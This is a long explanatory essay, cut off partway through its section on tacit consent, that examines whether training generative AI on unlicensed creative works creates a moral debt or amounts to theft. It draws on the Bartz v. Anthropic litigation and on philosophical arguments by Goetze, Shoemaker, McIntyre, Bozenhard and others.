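# Was generative AI built on unpaid debts? Objections to how training data was obtained, before and after a model exists

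## What is the objection, and what does training involve?

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, music, video or computer code in response to a request. They learn to do this from an enormous collection of examples, called training data. For most models, the examples are works that people made, such as novels, news reports, photographs, songs, forum posts and software. Most of those people never agreed to this use of their work and received nothing for it. Many now believe that the companies that built the models wronged them, or at least owe them something.

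The best-known short version of the complaint is the one-sentence Statement on AI Training. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who had worked for years in AI companies, opened it for signature in October 2024. Its signatories call the unlicensed use of creative works in training a "major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works" and want it forbidden. Early signatories included Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA and Thom Yorke of Radiohead (Fortune, 2024), as well as the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro (The Art Newspaper, 2024). The statement had over 36,000 signatures that December, according to the publishers' association ALPSP (2024), and nearly 50,000 by spring 2025, according to Publishers Weekly.

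Taken literally, the sentence is about harm to livelihoods. That is a different complaint from being owed a debt for past use, which even a retired poet who lost no income could claim. Newton-Rex makes both complaints. He told a forum in Washington that AI companies pay up to a million dollars for an engineer and up to a billion to build a model, and then expect the third ingredient, other people's work, for free.

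### One novel's path into a model

Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* is a good example because she and two other authors sued Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and the lawsuit made the details public. The US District Court for the Northern District of California traced the books from download to finished product in its *Order on Fair Use* (2025). At least one work by each author went through every stage. The court did not name those works, so *The Lost Night* stands in here for whichever of Bartz's novels it was.

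Anthropic first had to obtain the book. In early 2021 a co-founder of the company downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew to be pirated. The company downloaded at least five million more copies that June from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and at least two million in July 2022 from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. *The Lost Night* was in all three. In 2024 the company switched to buying print books and bought millions, many of them second-hand. *The Lost Night* was among them too. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. The company put all the pirated and scanned copies in a central library that it meant to keep forever.

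Most training text comes from scraping, in which automated programs go from website to website copying what they find. Scraped text made up 82 per cent of the training mix, by weight, for OpenAI's GPT-3, according to the US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). A scraped review that quotes a paragraph of *The Lost Night* could carry that piece of the novel into a model even if the developer never used a pirate library.

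Engineers then chose the books they thought most useful, made a working copy of each, and cleaned it with software that removed page numbers, headers and other repeated text. Cleaning a web page removes "next" buttons and counts of likes, and sometimes also the line that names the author or copyright owner.

Software then split the cleaned text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaced each token with a number. The novel was now a long string of numbers, the only form in which a model can process it.

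Training proper is a guessing exercise, repeated on a vast scale. A model is a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, and at the start the weights are random. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next:

P(next token | all the tokens before it)

The training software compares this forecast with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The Copyright Office gives the example of a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Training on it makes "people" slightly more likely after "There are few". A children's novel by Lemony Snicket has a sentence that begins "There are few sights", so training on that makes "sights" slightly more likely too. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to reflect patterns found across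 many texts, such as grammar, common facts and how writers build a scene. They can also hold passages from particular texts almost word for word, which is called memorisation.

When training ends, the developer keeps the weights and can set aside the tokenised copies. When a user types a request, the model computes a probable continuation one token at a time. Anthropic placed filters between the model and its users, and the authors who sued did not allege that Claude had ever given anyone a copy of their books. Anthropic kept its library, including books it had decided never to train on again.

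### Five acts

At least five things happened in that story: obtaining the copies, training on them, keeping the resulting model, offering it to users, and using it. A person can approve of some and condemn others. Someone might object to downloading a novel from a pirate library but not to training on a copy bought in a shop, which is roughly the position the court took. Someone else might think training is harmless in itself and object only when the company sells a service that competes with the novelist.

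Different people often commit the different acts, so anyone making an accusation has to specify who did what. Someone else had assembled Books3 before Anthropic found it. Meta trained its Llama 3 models and published the weights, and Perplexity and Nvidia then trained them further to make their own models. A student who asks a chatbot to tidy up an essay has not copied anyone's novel.

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's *Talkin’ ’Bout AI Generation* divides the process more finely, into a supply chain of eight stages, to identify every point at which somebody makes a choice with legal consequences. It also warns that the stages are connected. For example, whether a model's output counts as fair use can depend on how somebody assembled the dataset years earlier. The warning applies to the ethics as well. The five acts can be judged separately, but a fault in one may affect the next.

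### What "publicly available" means

Developers often describe their training data as "publicly available", which means only that people can access it, though readers often take it to mean free to use. "Public domain" means that no copyright applies, usually because it has expired. "Unlicensed" means that the user had no permission from the rights holder, whether or not the law required it. "Pirated" means that somebody made or shared the copy unlawfully. One book can fall under several of these labels at once, as *The Lost Night* does.

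| Material | Free for anyone to read online? | Under copyright? | Permission for reuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pride and Prejudice* (1813) | Yes | No, public domain | None needed |
| A typical Wikipedia article | Yes | Yes | Yes, with conditions such as giving credit |
| A personal blog post | Yes | Yes | Usually none |
| *The Lost Night*, bought in print and scanned | No | Yes | None for training |
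| *The Lost Night*, from a pirate library | Only as an unlawful copy | Yes | None |

The Copyright Office points out that "publicly available" does not mean "authorized". Its example is the Pile, a dataset that several developers used to train language models. The Pile contained Wikipedia, whose contributors permit reuse, and the books in Books3, whose authors did not give permission.

It can be hard to tell the two kinds apart. Joe Mullin wrote in Techdirt in June 2026 that copyright information on the open web is often incomplete, missing or impossible to check. That is a fair excuse for a developer who scraped a billion web pages, but a poor one for downloading Library Genesis, which came with a catalogue of titles and authors and which Anthropic knew to be a pirate collection.

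The creator of a work and its rightsholder are often different too. Bartz set up a company to market the novels, and the company joined the lawsuit. Many journalists, illustrators and session musicians hold no rights in what they made, so a payment to the rightsholder may never reach the creator.

Neither these labels nor a court ruling can settle the moral question. Fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, depends on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the work's market. Judges weigh these factors to decide what arrangement serves the progress of science and the arts. They are not deciding whether an author deserves a share of the proceeds, so a lawful use can still leave someone with a fair grievance. *Keeping the Internet Human* (Hollich, 2026) lists conflicting decisions from the United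 States, India, Germany and Britain. If morality simply followed the law, the same act of training would be innocent in one country and wrong in another. In late October 2026, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, was still urging its view on the American court that is hearing the main cases against OpenAI.

### Debt, compensation and restitution

Suppose you go away for the weekend and leave your van in the street. Your neighbour, who has a key for emergencies, takes it without asking, spends Saturday moving a stranger's furniture, and earns £300. The van is back by Sunday evening with a full tank. The wear on the tyres comes to perhaps £10.

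Most people would think the neighbour owes you something. That is a moral debt, a duty to give something to someone because of what one took from them or gained through them, whether or not they could win in court. Its size depends on what one measures. Compensation is based on your loss, so the neighbour should pay you £10. Restitution is based on the neighbour's gain, which suggests £300, though the neighbour could object that most of that came from a day of carrying wardrobes.

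The gap between loss and gain is even wider for *The Lost Night*. Bartz's loss from one more copy might be the price of the book, a licence fee, or some sales to readers who use a chatbot instead. Anthropic gained a part, however small, of a service that was bringing in over a billion dollars a year at the time of the lawsuit. Like the neighbour, the company can say that most of the value came from its own engineers and computers.

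### The argument and its critics

Put in steps, the objection runs like this:

1. Developers needed other people's works to build their models.
2. The makers of those works neither agreed to this use nor received payment for it.
3. Whoever takes what others have made, without agreement or payment, owes them something for it.
4. Developers have not paid what they owe.

It follows that developers owe a moral debt to the people whose work they used. Different critics dispute each step of this argument.

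Those who reject premise 1 say that developers could have managed without the works, and the premise is indeed too strong as it stands. The Northern District of California court found that Anthropic could have trained its models without books like Bartz's, or without any books, by spending more on staff writers, engineers and electricity. Researchers at Cornell trained an image model on about 70 million pictures under Creative Commons licences, which let the public reuse a work on stated terms. They reported results comparable to Stable Diffusion 2, a well-known model trained on more than thirty times as much data. But the objection needs only the weaker premise that developers gained from the works. Your neighbour still profited from using your van, even if they could have hired one. The court's finding that Anthropic prized such books for the quality of their writing supports this weaker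 premise. A version of the criticism that is harder to answer grants that developers needed books in general but denies that they needed any particular book. On this view, removing *The Lost Night* from a library of millions would make no noticeable difference. If that is right, it would reduce the size of any one author's claim more than it would weaken the claim of authors as a whole.

Premise 2 looks solid for novels. Anthropic paid for its print copies, but the money spent on a used book goes to the seller, not the author, and buying a book doesn't mean the author has agreed to training. Asking for permission was also possible. In 2024 the man Anthropic had hired to acquire books wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse, and the court thought he might have reached agreements if he had continued them. Critics of this premise have a better case with the open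 web, where they argue that people who post publicly have accepted that machines will read their posts too.

The deepest disagreement is over premise 3. These critics say that everyone learns from books, and nobody thinks a novelist owes royalties to every author they have read. The court agreed, saying that people may have to pay to get hold of a text, but that charging them each time they draw on it in later writing "would be unthinkable". Newton-Rex answers in Publishers Weekly that artists accept learning from one another as part of the social contract of being a creator, but that no such contract covers a rich company that copies everything it can reach to build a competitor to them all. Some critics go further and deny that training takes anything, since the author still has the book.

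A last group accepts that there was a debt and says that developers are paying it. Anthropic settled the authors' lawsuit in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books, as IPWatchdog reported in *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech’s Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026). Some companies now license what they train on, as even the creators behind a newer protest acknowledge, according to Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026). These payments cover a small part of what developers used. Three months before the settlement, the court had ruled that the training was lawful but the pirated library was not. The $1.5 billion is therefore best understood as payment for how Anthropic obtained the books, and anyone who thinks that training on them created a separate debt will regard that debt as unpaid.

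## Is training on other people's work a kind of theft?

If Anthropic had bought a new copy of every book it used, nobody could complain about pirate libraries, and the authors would have received their ordinary royalties. Many writers and artists would still say that the company had stolen from them, because they object to the training itself. The charge seems odd at first, because someone whose bicycle is stolen no longer has it, while Andrea Bartz would still have her manuscript, her copyright and her readers.

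In *AI Art is Theft*, the philosopher Trystan Goetze (2024) carefully defends the charge of theft. The paper is about image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, but Goetze says its argument, if it works, also applies to ChatGPT and any other generative model whose developers took people's work without permission. Goetze sets aside whether the pictures are real art, partly because critics in the 1860s raised similar doubts about photographs. The paper starts from the statements of protesting artists, who mean several different things by "theft".

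### Heist, plagiarism and style

In 2023 a group of artists, journalists and academics published an open letter that called image generators "effectively the greatest art heist in history". Taken literally, this is wrong, because a heist removes a work so that its owner can no longer enjoy or sell it, while scraping leaves every picture where it was. Goetze reads "heist" as emphasis.

A plagiarist steals credit by claiming to have made something that somebody else made. The victim keeps the work but loses the recognition. Image generators sometimes produce near-copies of pictures from their training data, which a user could pass off as original. Goetze thinks this happens too rarely to make the whole technology theft. A student who hands in a generated picture as a painting assignment has deceived the teacher, but would have done nothing wrong by openly saying where the picture came from.

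Imitation of style is more serious. Soon after Stable Diffusion was released, users found that adding the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski's name to their requests produced better fantasy scenes. Rutkowski and others say that interest in their commissioned work then fell. Stability AI, the company behind the software, disabled the use of his name only after he objected publicly. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen worried about forgery. Trolls had already edited racist messages into her comics, and software that draws in her style could make such forgeries much easier.

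These are real injuries, but beginners have always imitated artists they admire, and the line between homage and rip-off has never been clear. And someone who asks for a picture of a lighthouse in no particular style isn't imitating anyone. Style theft might be a reason to condemn some uses of a generator, but it doesn't show that training one was theft.

### Stolen grain

Goetze thinks the artists' central complaint is about the theft of labour. One artist, in a tweet since deleted, imagined robots that fly into a farmer's field, harvest the wheat and deliver it to bakers. The bakers make good bread, but the farmer grew the wheat and got nothing for it. The theft he describes differs from exploitation in Karl Marx's sense, in which workers sell their labour to an employer for less than its full value. Artists usually own their tools and never sold the AI companies anything.

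To explain what is wrong with taking the wheat, Goetze turns to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who tried to explain how anyone comes to own anything. Applied to art, the argument runs as follows:

1. People own themselves, and therefore own their labour.
2. Someone who works on materials that are free for all to use mixes that labour with them, and so comes to own the result.
3. Artists work on materials of this kind, such as language, ideas, techniques and works in the public domain.
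4. So artists own the works they make.
5. Taking what someone else owns, and using it without permission to make something new, is theft, even if the taker adds labour of their own.

Goetze compares a model built from scraped pictures to a cake made with stolen grain. The thief did some baking, but had no right to the grain and so cannot claim the cake. (Who owns a thing made from another person's materials is a puzzle.) In the same way, a developer who scrapes pictures has no right to build a model from them.

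Some critics say that Locke meant to reward toil, whereas artists enjoy what they do. Goetze replies that much creative work is unpleasant, and that we don't deny people their property just because they liked making it. Robert Nozick raised a deeper difficulty in 1974 when he asked what "mixing" labour means. If he poured his tomato juice into the sea, he asked, would he come to own the sea or just waste the juice? Goetze sets this problem aside, which is reasonable in a short paper but leaves step 2 undefended.

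Others reject step 4, holding that authors own their works only to the extent that the law provides. The essay *Copyright & AI*, on the writer Gwern's website, calls copyright "a legal gimmick invented recently for narrow pragmatic purposes". In the United States the purpose is to promote progress, so on this view copyright does not exist to protect an artist from losing a commission to Stable Diffusion. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Copyright Should Not Protect Artists From Artificial Intelligence*, likewise hold that intellectual property exists to encourage new ideas and is not a welfare scheme for artists. The philosopher Adam Moore, in *Intellectual Property, Personality, and Misrepresentation*, sets out the rival tradition, in which people who choose to labour and think are entitled to what they produce.

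The appeal to the purpose of copyright proves less than it seems to, because people can have claims over their work that no statute created. The Roman poet Martial accused a rival of plagiarism about sixteen centuries before Britain passed the first copyright act, and his complaint could be valid without such a law.

The argument is weakest where it compares creative work to grain. A novel is still there after a million people have used it, but a farmer cannot sell wheat that has already become somebody's bread. Copyhype, a copyright blog, makes the same complaint as Newton-Rex and compares authors' work with the chips and electricity that AI companies pay for, but electricity can also be used only once. Thomas Jefferson wrote in an 1813 letter, quoted in *Copyright & AI*, that ideas can be shared without loss, just as someone can light a candle from his without leaving him in the dark.

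Goetze accepts this and redefines theft as using something without the consent of the person with a claim to it, whether or not that person loses anything. Some wrongs are like this. A neighbour who borrows your van without asking wrongs you even if the tyres show no wear. English law treats taking a vehicle without consent as a separate offence from theft, because the taker needn't intend to keep it. But the name of the wrong matters less than another difference between vans and novels. Almost any use of your van needs your permission, while most uses of a published novel, such as reading it, reviewing it, arguing with it and learning from it, do not. The question is whether training belongs with these uses.

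### Either much art is theft or none is

Goetze recognizes that calling training theft raises a difficulty, because artists also learn their craft from other people's paintings, many of them still under copyright. If using a work without permission is theft, then a painter who studies Rutkowski's dragons to learn how to paint scales is a thief, and so is nearly every other artist. But if learning from a work is harmless because its maker loses nothing, then training looks harmless too. Goetze responds that training differs from human learning in three ways that matter morally.

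Goetze's first objection is that the benefits are distributed unfairly. Locke said that people may take from the common stock only if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. That rule doesn't apply directly, because copying a picture uses nothing up, but Goetze keeps the idea of a fair share and combines it with the American philosopher John Rawls's theory that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. A human artist studies a limited number of works and paints slowly, while a generator draws on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures and makes new ones in seconds. Opportunity and income then pass from illustrators to companies like OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Artists like Karla Ortiz, who said "That data is my artwork, that's my life," also lose some of the social basis of their self-respect when an entire industry ignores their wishes.

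This argument has two problems. Rawls was writing about the rules of a whole society, whose poorest members are mostly not professional illustrators, but Goetze compares only people within the creative trades and leaves out the refugee who can now make a decent flyer for free. More importantly, the unfairness doesn't depend on the taking. Goetze admits that paying artists royalties would not cure it. Living artists might lose just as many commissions to a model trained only on painters who died before 1900, even though nothing had been stolen from them. An unfair outcome may be a good reason for taxes or regulation, but it doesn't make otherwise innocent training a form of theft.

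Goetze's point about consent is stronger. Artists don't usually ask each other for permission, and Goetze thinks they needn't, because people who share their art know and accept that other artists will learn from it. Nobody had a similar understanding about mass copying to build an image generator. Goetze compares this to Facebook, where people post holiday photographs for their friends and the company uses the information to sell advertising. Goetze says that when no accepted practice covers a use, one has to ask permission. Kai Spiekermann and colleagues support this view. They argued in 2021 that taking information from others without consent is generally impermissible, and gave secretly copying someone's notes as one example.

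The answer depends on whether new uses of a work are allowed by default. Goetze treats a new use as forbidden until people have accepted it. The blogger GiovanH takes the opposite view in *why training ai cant be ip theft* (2025), arguing that copyright reserves a short list of acts to the author, mainly copying, and that people may do anything else unless a specific rule forbids it. Secretly copying notes seems wrong largely because notes are private, and our intuitions about published work are different. A scholar who uses software to count the adjectives in ten thousand novels is doing something few of the novelists foresaw, but it would be strange to call the scholar a thief.

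So training is not wrong merely because it is new or because an artist objects to it. A novelist, for example, has no right to forbid rivals to read her books. Goetze needs to explain why authors may refuse this particular use. The obvious reasons are that a generator competes with them and that someone else gets rich, which leads back to the argument about fair shares.

For the third difference, Goetze borrows an idea from Shoshana Zuboff, a critic of the technology industry. In what Zuboff calls the conquest pattern, a powerful party takes a resource, declares a right to it, and keeps the profits, while the resource's previous holders face ruin. Zuboff finds this pattern in both the Spanish conquest in Central America and the growth of Google, and Goetze extends it to the makers of image generators. But Spain took land from people who had a right to it and could no longer live on it afterwards,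 whereas it is disputed whether artists have a comparable right against training. The comparison does draw attention to power. If training wrongs artists, the wrong is worse when a rich company does it to thousands of people who cannot afford a lawyer, but a separate argument is needed to show that training wrongs them.

### David Davidson and the Louvre notebook

Another philosopher, Eric Shoemaker, answered Goetze in a 2024 paper, *Is AI Art Theft?* Shoemaker asks whether artists have a moral claim to a new kind of copyright that would let them forbid training. He imagines an illustrator, David Davidson, who posts his work online and makes a modest living from commissions. A fan posts a picture of a Valkyrie riding a griffon "in the style of David Davidson", made with Midjourney. Another fan has paid Davidson to draw Sherlock Holmes playing chess with Watson. Davidson has spent hours on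 the drawing and is still finishing it when that fan posts a version that Midjourney made in seconds.

Davidson has three complaints. First, he will lose customers, which Shoemaker calls economic displacement. Second, Midjourney is free-riding, because it now profits from the style he developed and the audience he built for it without having contributed to either. Third, he has lost control of what appears in his style, including posters for political causes he detests.

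Shoemaker sympathizes with Davidson but doesn't think anyone has stolen from him. Power looms ruined weavers without taking any of their cloth, so losing customers to a machine is not by itself a sign of theft. Shoemaker answers the free-riding complaint with a story. You walk through the sculpture rooms of the Louvre with a journal, writing down the sculptures' heights, materials, curves and shadows, the emotions they evoke, and how these features tend to go together. Then you sell the journal to a friend who wants to be a sculptor. The journal is valuable and draws on other people's work, but no page of it is a copy of a sculpture. Shoemaker thinks a trained model is related to its training pictures as the journal is to the sculptures.

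Most of the sculptors in the story are long dead, but its point doesn't seem to depend on that. If the journal instead covered the studio of one living sculptor, and the friend used it to open a rival studio across the road, the sculptor would have every reason to be angry with you, but "thief" would still seem the wrong word.

But one flaw in the comparison is that training begins with copies, and you never copied a sculpture. Anthropic made several copies of each book before adjusting any of its model's weights. Shoemaker replies that these copies are an intermediate step that no audience sees. That matters if copyright exists to control publication, but a follower of Locke will say that copying a work uses it even if no audience sees the copy.

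The other flaw in the analogy is that your journal could not produce a sculpture, while a model can sometimes reproduce a picture. GiovanH argues that models cannot contain copies, and quotes Kit Walsh's calculation that Stable Diffusion is a file of about four gigabytes trained on more than five billion images. That is less than one byte per image, which is too little to store a single letter of plain text. But this is an average, and *Some Thoughts on AI Art*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model can memorise some things and not others. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues trained image models on a standard collection of tiny pictures and got back close copies of 1,280 of them, about 2.5 per cent of the collection. GiovanH accepts that memorisation occurs and regards it as a bug, usually caused by duplicates in the training data. The journal analogy therefore fits most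 works, but not the few that a model has memorised.

For the rest, Davidson needs a right that covers use as well as copying. A patent is a right of that kind, because it lets an inventor stop other people from making, using or selling an invention. Because patents restrict everyone else so heavily, governments make them hard to get. In the United States an invention must be new, useful and not obvious, and only 55.8 per cent of the applications filed between 1996 and 2005 led to a patent. Copyright restricts other people less, and in exchange it is much easier to get. Anyone who writes a limerick holds the copyright as soon as it is written down.

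Shoemaker objects that a right against training would be as broad as a patent and as easy to get as a copyright. Artists constantly use each other's work to learn and to find ideas, so they would need licences for their influences. Most of the licence fees would go to the companies that own the best-known characters and films, and a struggling illustrator would probably pay more in fees than they received.

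*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a narrower right, a "learnright", that would apply only to AI training. One of its reasons is that AI systems can process such enormous amounts of material. Shoemaker calls such a right ad hoc, arguing that once we agree human artists may learn from Davidson's work, the only reason left to stop machines is to protect artists from competition, which is a protection weavers never got. Shoemaker also expects buyers of pictures to gain more than artists lose.

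This is too quick, because we often have different rules for the same act at different scales. In many places a person may fish from the beach with a rod without a licence, while the owner of a trawler needs one. A learnright could be a sensible rule of the same sort. But requiring a licence for trawlers doesn't imply that their owners were stealing fish before the law required one, and in the same way, a learnright would not show that Midjourney stole from Davidson.

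Shoemaker's position is closer to Goetze's than the titles of their papers suggest. Shoemaker compares generated images to an invasive plant. There is nothing wrong with it growing in the same soil as the native plants, but it may crowd them out. Shoemaker's preferred remedy is a large increase in public funding for the arts. In *The AI-Copyright Trap*, the legal scholar Carys Craig (2025) also thinks copyright is the wrong tool and likely to do more harm than good.

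For the remaining case, the posters, Shoemaker considers a different tradition, which goes back to a 1785 essay by Immanuel Kant. Kant held that a book is its author's speech, and that publishing it without permission makes the author speak against their will. Shoemaker replies that training a model doesn't communicate anything to anyone. Publishing a political poster in Davidson's style does communicate something, but it makes Davidson the speaker only if people think he made the poster, and then whoever misled them is at fault. If Davidson owned the style itself, every human imitator would wrong him too.

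### Do people and machines learn differently?

*Some Thoughts on AI Art* lists several differences between a person who learns from copyrighted works and a model trained on them. A person can see and paint only so many pictures, while a model can take in a significant fraction of everything people have made and then supply the whole market. Models also need far more examples than people do to generalise, which the post suggests may mean they learn something shallow from each, perhaps closer to plagiarism. Artists usually try not to steal ideas, but most models had no safeguards against infringement when the post appeared. Finally, the law has always given weight to whether the learner is a person.

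Some of these differences are a poor basis for a moral rule because they may not last. The artists who sued Stability AI in 2023 said in their complaint that a human could easily draw a dog wearing a baseball cap while eating ice cream and that the company's software could not. Image generators now draw that dog easily. The need for huge amounts of data may shrink too. It can also be used to argue either side, because if a model takes very little from each picture, any debt for each one is also very small.

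Another possible reason to call training theft is that AI systems lack understanding. Moore argues in a new book that they do not grasp the meaning of what they generate, according to *Professor advocates for intellectual property rights in world of AI* (Schwartz, 2026). That may be true, but it is hard to see how it bears on theft. A burglar can steal a painting without understanding it, and a student who mechanically copies brushstrokes as an exercise has stolen nothing.

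The difference in scale is real and will probably grow. As with the trawler, it is a reason for regulation. Philosophers have recently tried to base their arguments instead on the fact that a model is not a person.

### Freedom of thought and the camera ban

In *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026), James McIntyre looks for a right that would stop developers without stopping human artists. *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (Bozenhard, 2026) sets out McIntyre's two arguments and replies to them. Both papers appeared in *Philosophy & Technology*.

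The first argument assumes, for the sake of argument, that creators have the patent-like rights that worried Shoemaker. When a person learns from a work, those rights conflict with the person's freedom of thought, which usually outweighs them. An AI model has no moral status and therefore no freedom of thought, so nothing outweighs the creator's right to forbid training on the work. McIntyre ultimately doubts that creators have such extensive rights.

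Another reason for doubt is that freedom of thought protects thinking, and patents don't interfere with thinking. An engineer may study a patented pump for as long as she likes, but may not build and sell one. If authors had similar rights, a young novelist could read *The Lost Night* freely but might still need a licence to publish a thriller that owed something to it, so the threat to human creativity would remain. It is also odd to ask whether the model has freedom of thought, since engineers train the model, and they have as much freedom of thought as anyone else.

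McIntyre prefers the second argument, which doesn't require a special right over learning. An art gallery may ban cameras while letting visitors look at the pictures and remember them. Similarly, a website's owner may block the programs that collect training data while admitting human readers. The argument is neat because such a rule restricts a copying technology without restricting learning.

Bozenhard objects that it protects the wrong person, because the camera ban belongs to the gallery, not to the painter. McIntyre answers that creators can bargain with the owners of galleries and websites and sometimes have considerable leverage. A few famous creators do, but most artists depend on galleries for their buyers and reputations, and their position online is even weaker. Meta trains its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no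 practical way to refuse. An illustrator who leaves Instagram in protest loses most of her audience.

The argument is even weaker in Bartz's case. Anthropic bought *The Lost Night* in print, so it owned that copy, and there was no other owner to set rules for its use as a gallery can. Penguin Random House has tried to impose something like the camera ban through a notice on its copyright page, which since October 2024 has forbidden readers to use the text for AI training. It is doubtful how far such a notice can bind someone who buys the book second-hand. Matt Perault (2026), in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, recalls that an early twentieth-century publisher printed a notice against reselling a book for less than a dollar, and the US Supreme Court refused to enforce it.

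### Who answers for what a model learns?

Bozenhard proposes that human artists have an "inspirational responsibility" for how they use other people's work. It is partly a moral responsibility to give credit and respect the interests of those they borrow from, and we blame plagiarists for failing at this. It is also aesthetic. We praise James Joyce for what *Ulysses* does with the *Odyssey*, and we may think less of fan fiction that adds nothing to its source. We can ask artists for their reasons, and they can answer. Even readers can be asked for their reasons, for example when they enjoy a book of misogynistic jokes.

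AI models are not persons, so we cannot sensibly blame them or ask them to justify themselves. Bozenhard believes that artists' concern for originality and credit, and their trust in one another, would decay if nobody had to answer for borrowing. He thinks this is a promising basis for restricting AI training without restricting human learning.

One could reply that developers can answer for the training. Bozenhard considers this in a parenthesis and says responsibility might then be so widely distributed that we would face an overabundance of it. But there would still be people who could answer. Investigators can still question the engineers after a bridge collapses, even if forty of them signed the drawings. The Anthropic co-founder who downloaded Books3, for example, could tell us why he did it.

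The proposal also doesn't explain why the model's inability to answer for this would allow the author to forbid it. A photocopier cannot answer for anything either, and that doesn't give authors a veto over photocopiers. Bozenhard acknowledges that it is still unclear what property right could follow from the proposal.

The idea is more convincing when applied to particular borrowings. Joyce could have explained what Leopold Bloom owes to Odysseus. Suppose a model generates a dragon that draws heavily on Rutkowski's pictures. The engineers probably never looked at them, and the user may never have heard of him, so nobody can say what was taken from him or why, as a human borrower normally could. Developers can answer for their choice of training data, but not for what the model drew from any one work in it.

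This is a good reason to demand more from developers. They could keep records of what they trained on, give credit where an influence is traceable, and refuse requests to imitate living artists by name, as Stability AI eventually did for Rutkowski. But a developer could do all of this, and meet most of Bozenhard's concern, without asking any artist for permission, so inspirational responsibility supports conditions on training better than it supports an artist's right to refuse it.

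### The freedom to learn

If developers are people who can answer for their actions, they can also claim the freedoms that people have. Perault argues on their behalf that anyone with lawful access to information may read it, analyse it and build on it, and should not lose that freedom by using AI to do so. Search engines copy web pages to index them, and the web would never have worked if they had needed an agreement with every publisher. A rule requiring permission for training would also favour the largest companies, which can afford the licences.

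Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, which would have to pay for the licences. That financial interest doesn't refute the argument, and others make a similar one. Onward's *permission to learn*, a report from a British think tank, argues that training does not reproduce or replace the original works. GiovanH thinks that artists are right to fear for their livelihoods, but that a right to stop others from learning from their work would be disastrous, because anyone who can see a picture can learn from it.

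*There Is No ‘Right to Train’*, from the artists' advocacy blog The Trichordist, replies that no statute contains such a right. This is a weak reply, because people don't need a statute to permit what no law forbids.

A better question is who learns from training. When Anthropic trained a model on *The Lost Night*, nobody at the company learned the story by doing so. GiovanH concedes that training is "not quite" learning, since the computer is a tool. We value the freedom to learn because it makes people better informed and harder to control. The engineers got a product, and although the freedom to make and sell products also deserves respect, we often limit it to protect other people's interests. Users do learn from the finished model, which counts strongly in its favour, but people also learn a great deal from libraries, which generally pay for their books.

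So the freedom to learn is a better defence for the scholar counting adjectives than for a company selling subscriptions. Its defenders also accept that the access must be lawful. Perault would not let developers get around paywalls. GiovanH goes much further and describes a model trained on pirated books as criminal proceeds, from which the company should earn nothing. The court drew its line in roughly the same place, between Anthropic's scanned books and its pirated ones. Most training text, however, comes from web pages that anyone could open.

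## Does publishing work online give permission to train on it?

The people who made those web pages usually put them online themselves. The Prindle Institute's *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?* sets out the objection that creators tacitly consented to training when they placed their work on the internet. If they did, premise 2 of the argument for a debt fails for much of the web, and it hardly matters whether training is a kind of theft.

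### When silence means yes

People sometimes agree without saying so. In an example from the philosopher A. John Simmons, retold in *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a company chairman tells the board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks, so they have all agreed to Tuesday. Their silence counts as agreement because they know the chairman has asked them something, they have time to answer, and, as the philosopher T. R. Edward notes in discussing Simmons, they have an easy way to object.

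Theorists usually say that people consent only if they act voluntarily, know what they are agreeing to, and intend to agree. Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, defends a looser standard. He once entered a port terminal in Barbados, past a sign stating that anyone who entered consented to a search. He thinks he consented by entering, even though he only intended to get to Bridgetown. He also doesn't require people to know what they are agreeing to, as long as they could reasonably be expected to know. Someone who orders dinner without realising that restaurants charge for food still owes the money, unless they have a good excuse for not knowing.

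Puryear wants to show that people consent to their government by staying in the country, so he has every reason to set a low standard for consent. That makes his standard a useful test for the web. Even on his view, people must know, or be in a position to know, roughly what they are agreeing to. They must also be able to refuse, and they must do, or fail to do, something that counts as agreement in that setting.

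### A blog post from 2009

Suppose a nurse in Leeds wrote a blog post in 2009 about her father's last winter, and a developer trained a chatbot on it twelve years later. She knew that strangers might read the post and that search engines would copy it for their indexes, but she could not have known that it would help a machine write condolence letters. Tech Policy Press' *A New Contract for Artists in the Age of Generative AI* observes that image generators used online works in ways few people could have anticipated even five years earlier. Her ignorance was blameless, so she did not consent even by Puryear's standard.

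A defender could reply that consent needn't cover every detail, and that the person who posted knew machines would copy her post for some purpose. But there is a limit to how vague an agreement can be. In another of Puryear's examples, a host announces that anyone who stays past ten o'clock agrees to pay towards the cleaning. A guest who loses track of time has to pay towards the cleaning, but the host can't charge him for a new kitchen.

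The argument is stronger when applied to the present, because the nurse has now heard of chatbots and her post is still online. But it is unclear whether she has agreed to its use in next year's models. Nobody has asked her, she may have lost the password years ago, and taking the post down would also hide it from the people she wrote it for.

### A photograph and new terms

Suppose a photographer joined a social media platform in 2012, accepted its terms and uploaded a wedding picture. Years later, the platform changed the terms to allow AI training. He had at least agreed to a set of terms. Gizmodo's *Penguin Adds a Do Not Scrape for AI Page to Its Books* says that social media terms now invariably permit training.

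One could object that the photographer was never free to refuse, since he may lose most of his customers if he leaves a big platform. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, holds that consent isn't binding if one side extracts it through an unfair bargaining advantage. But Puryear thinks that staying in a country can be voluntary even when leaving is very hard, and closing an account is easier than emigrating.

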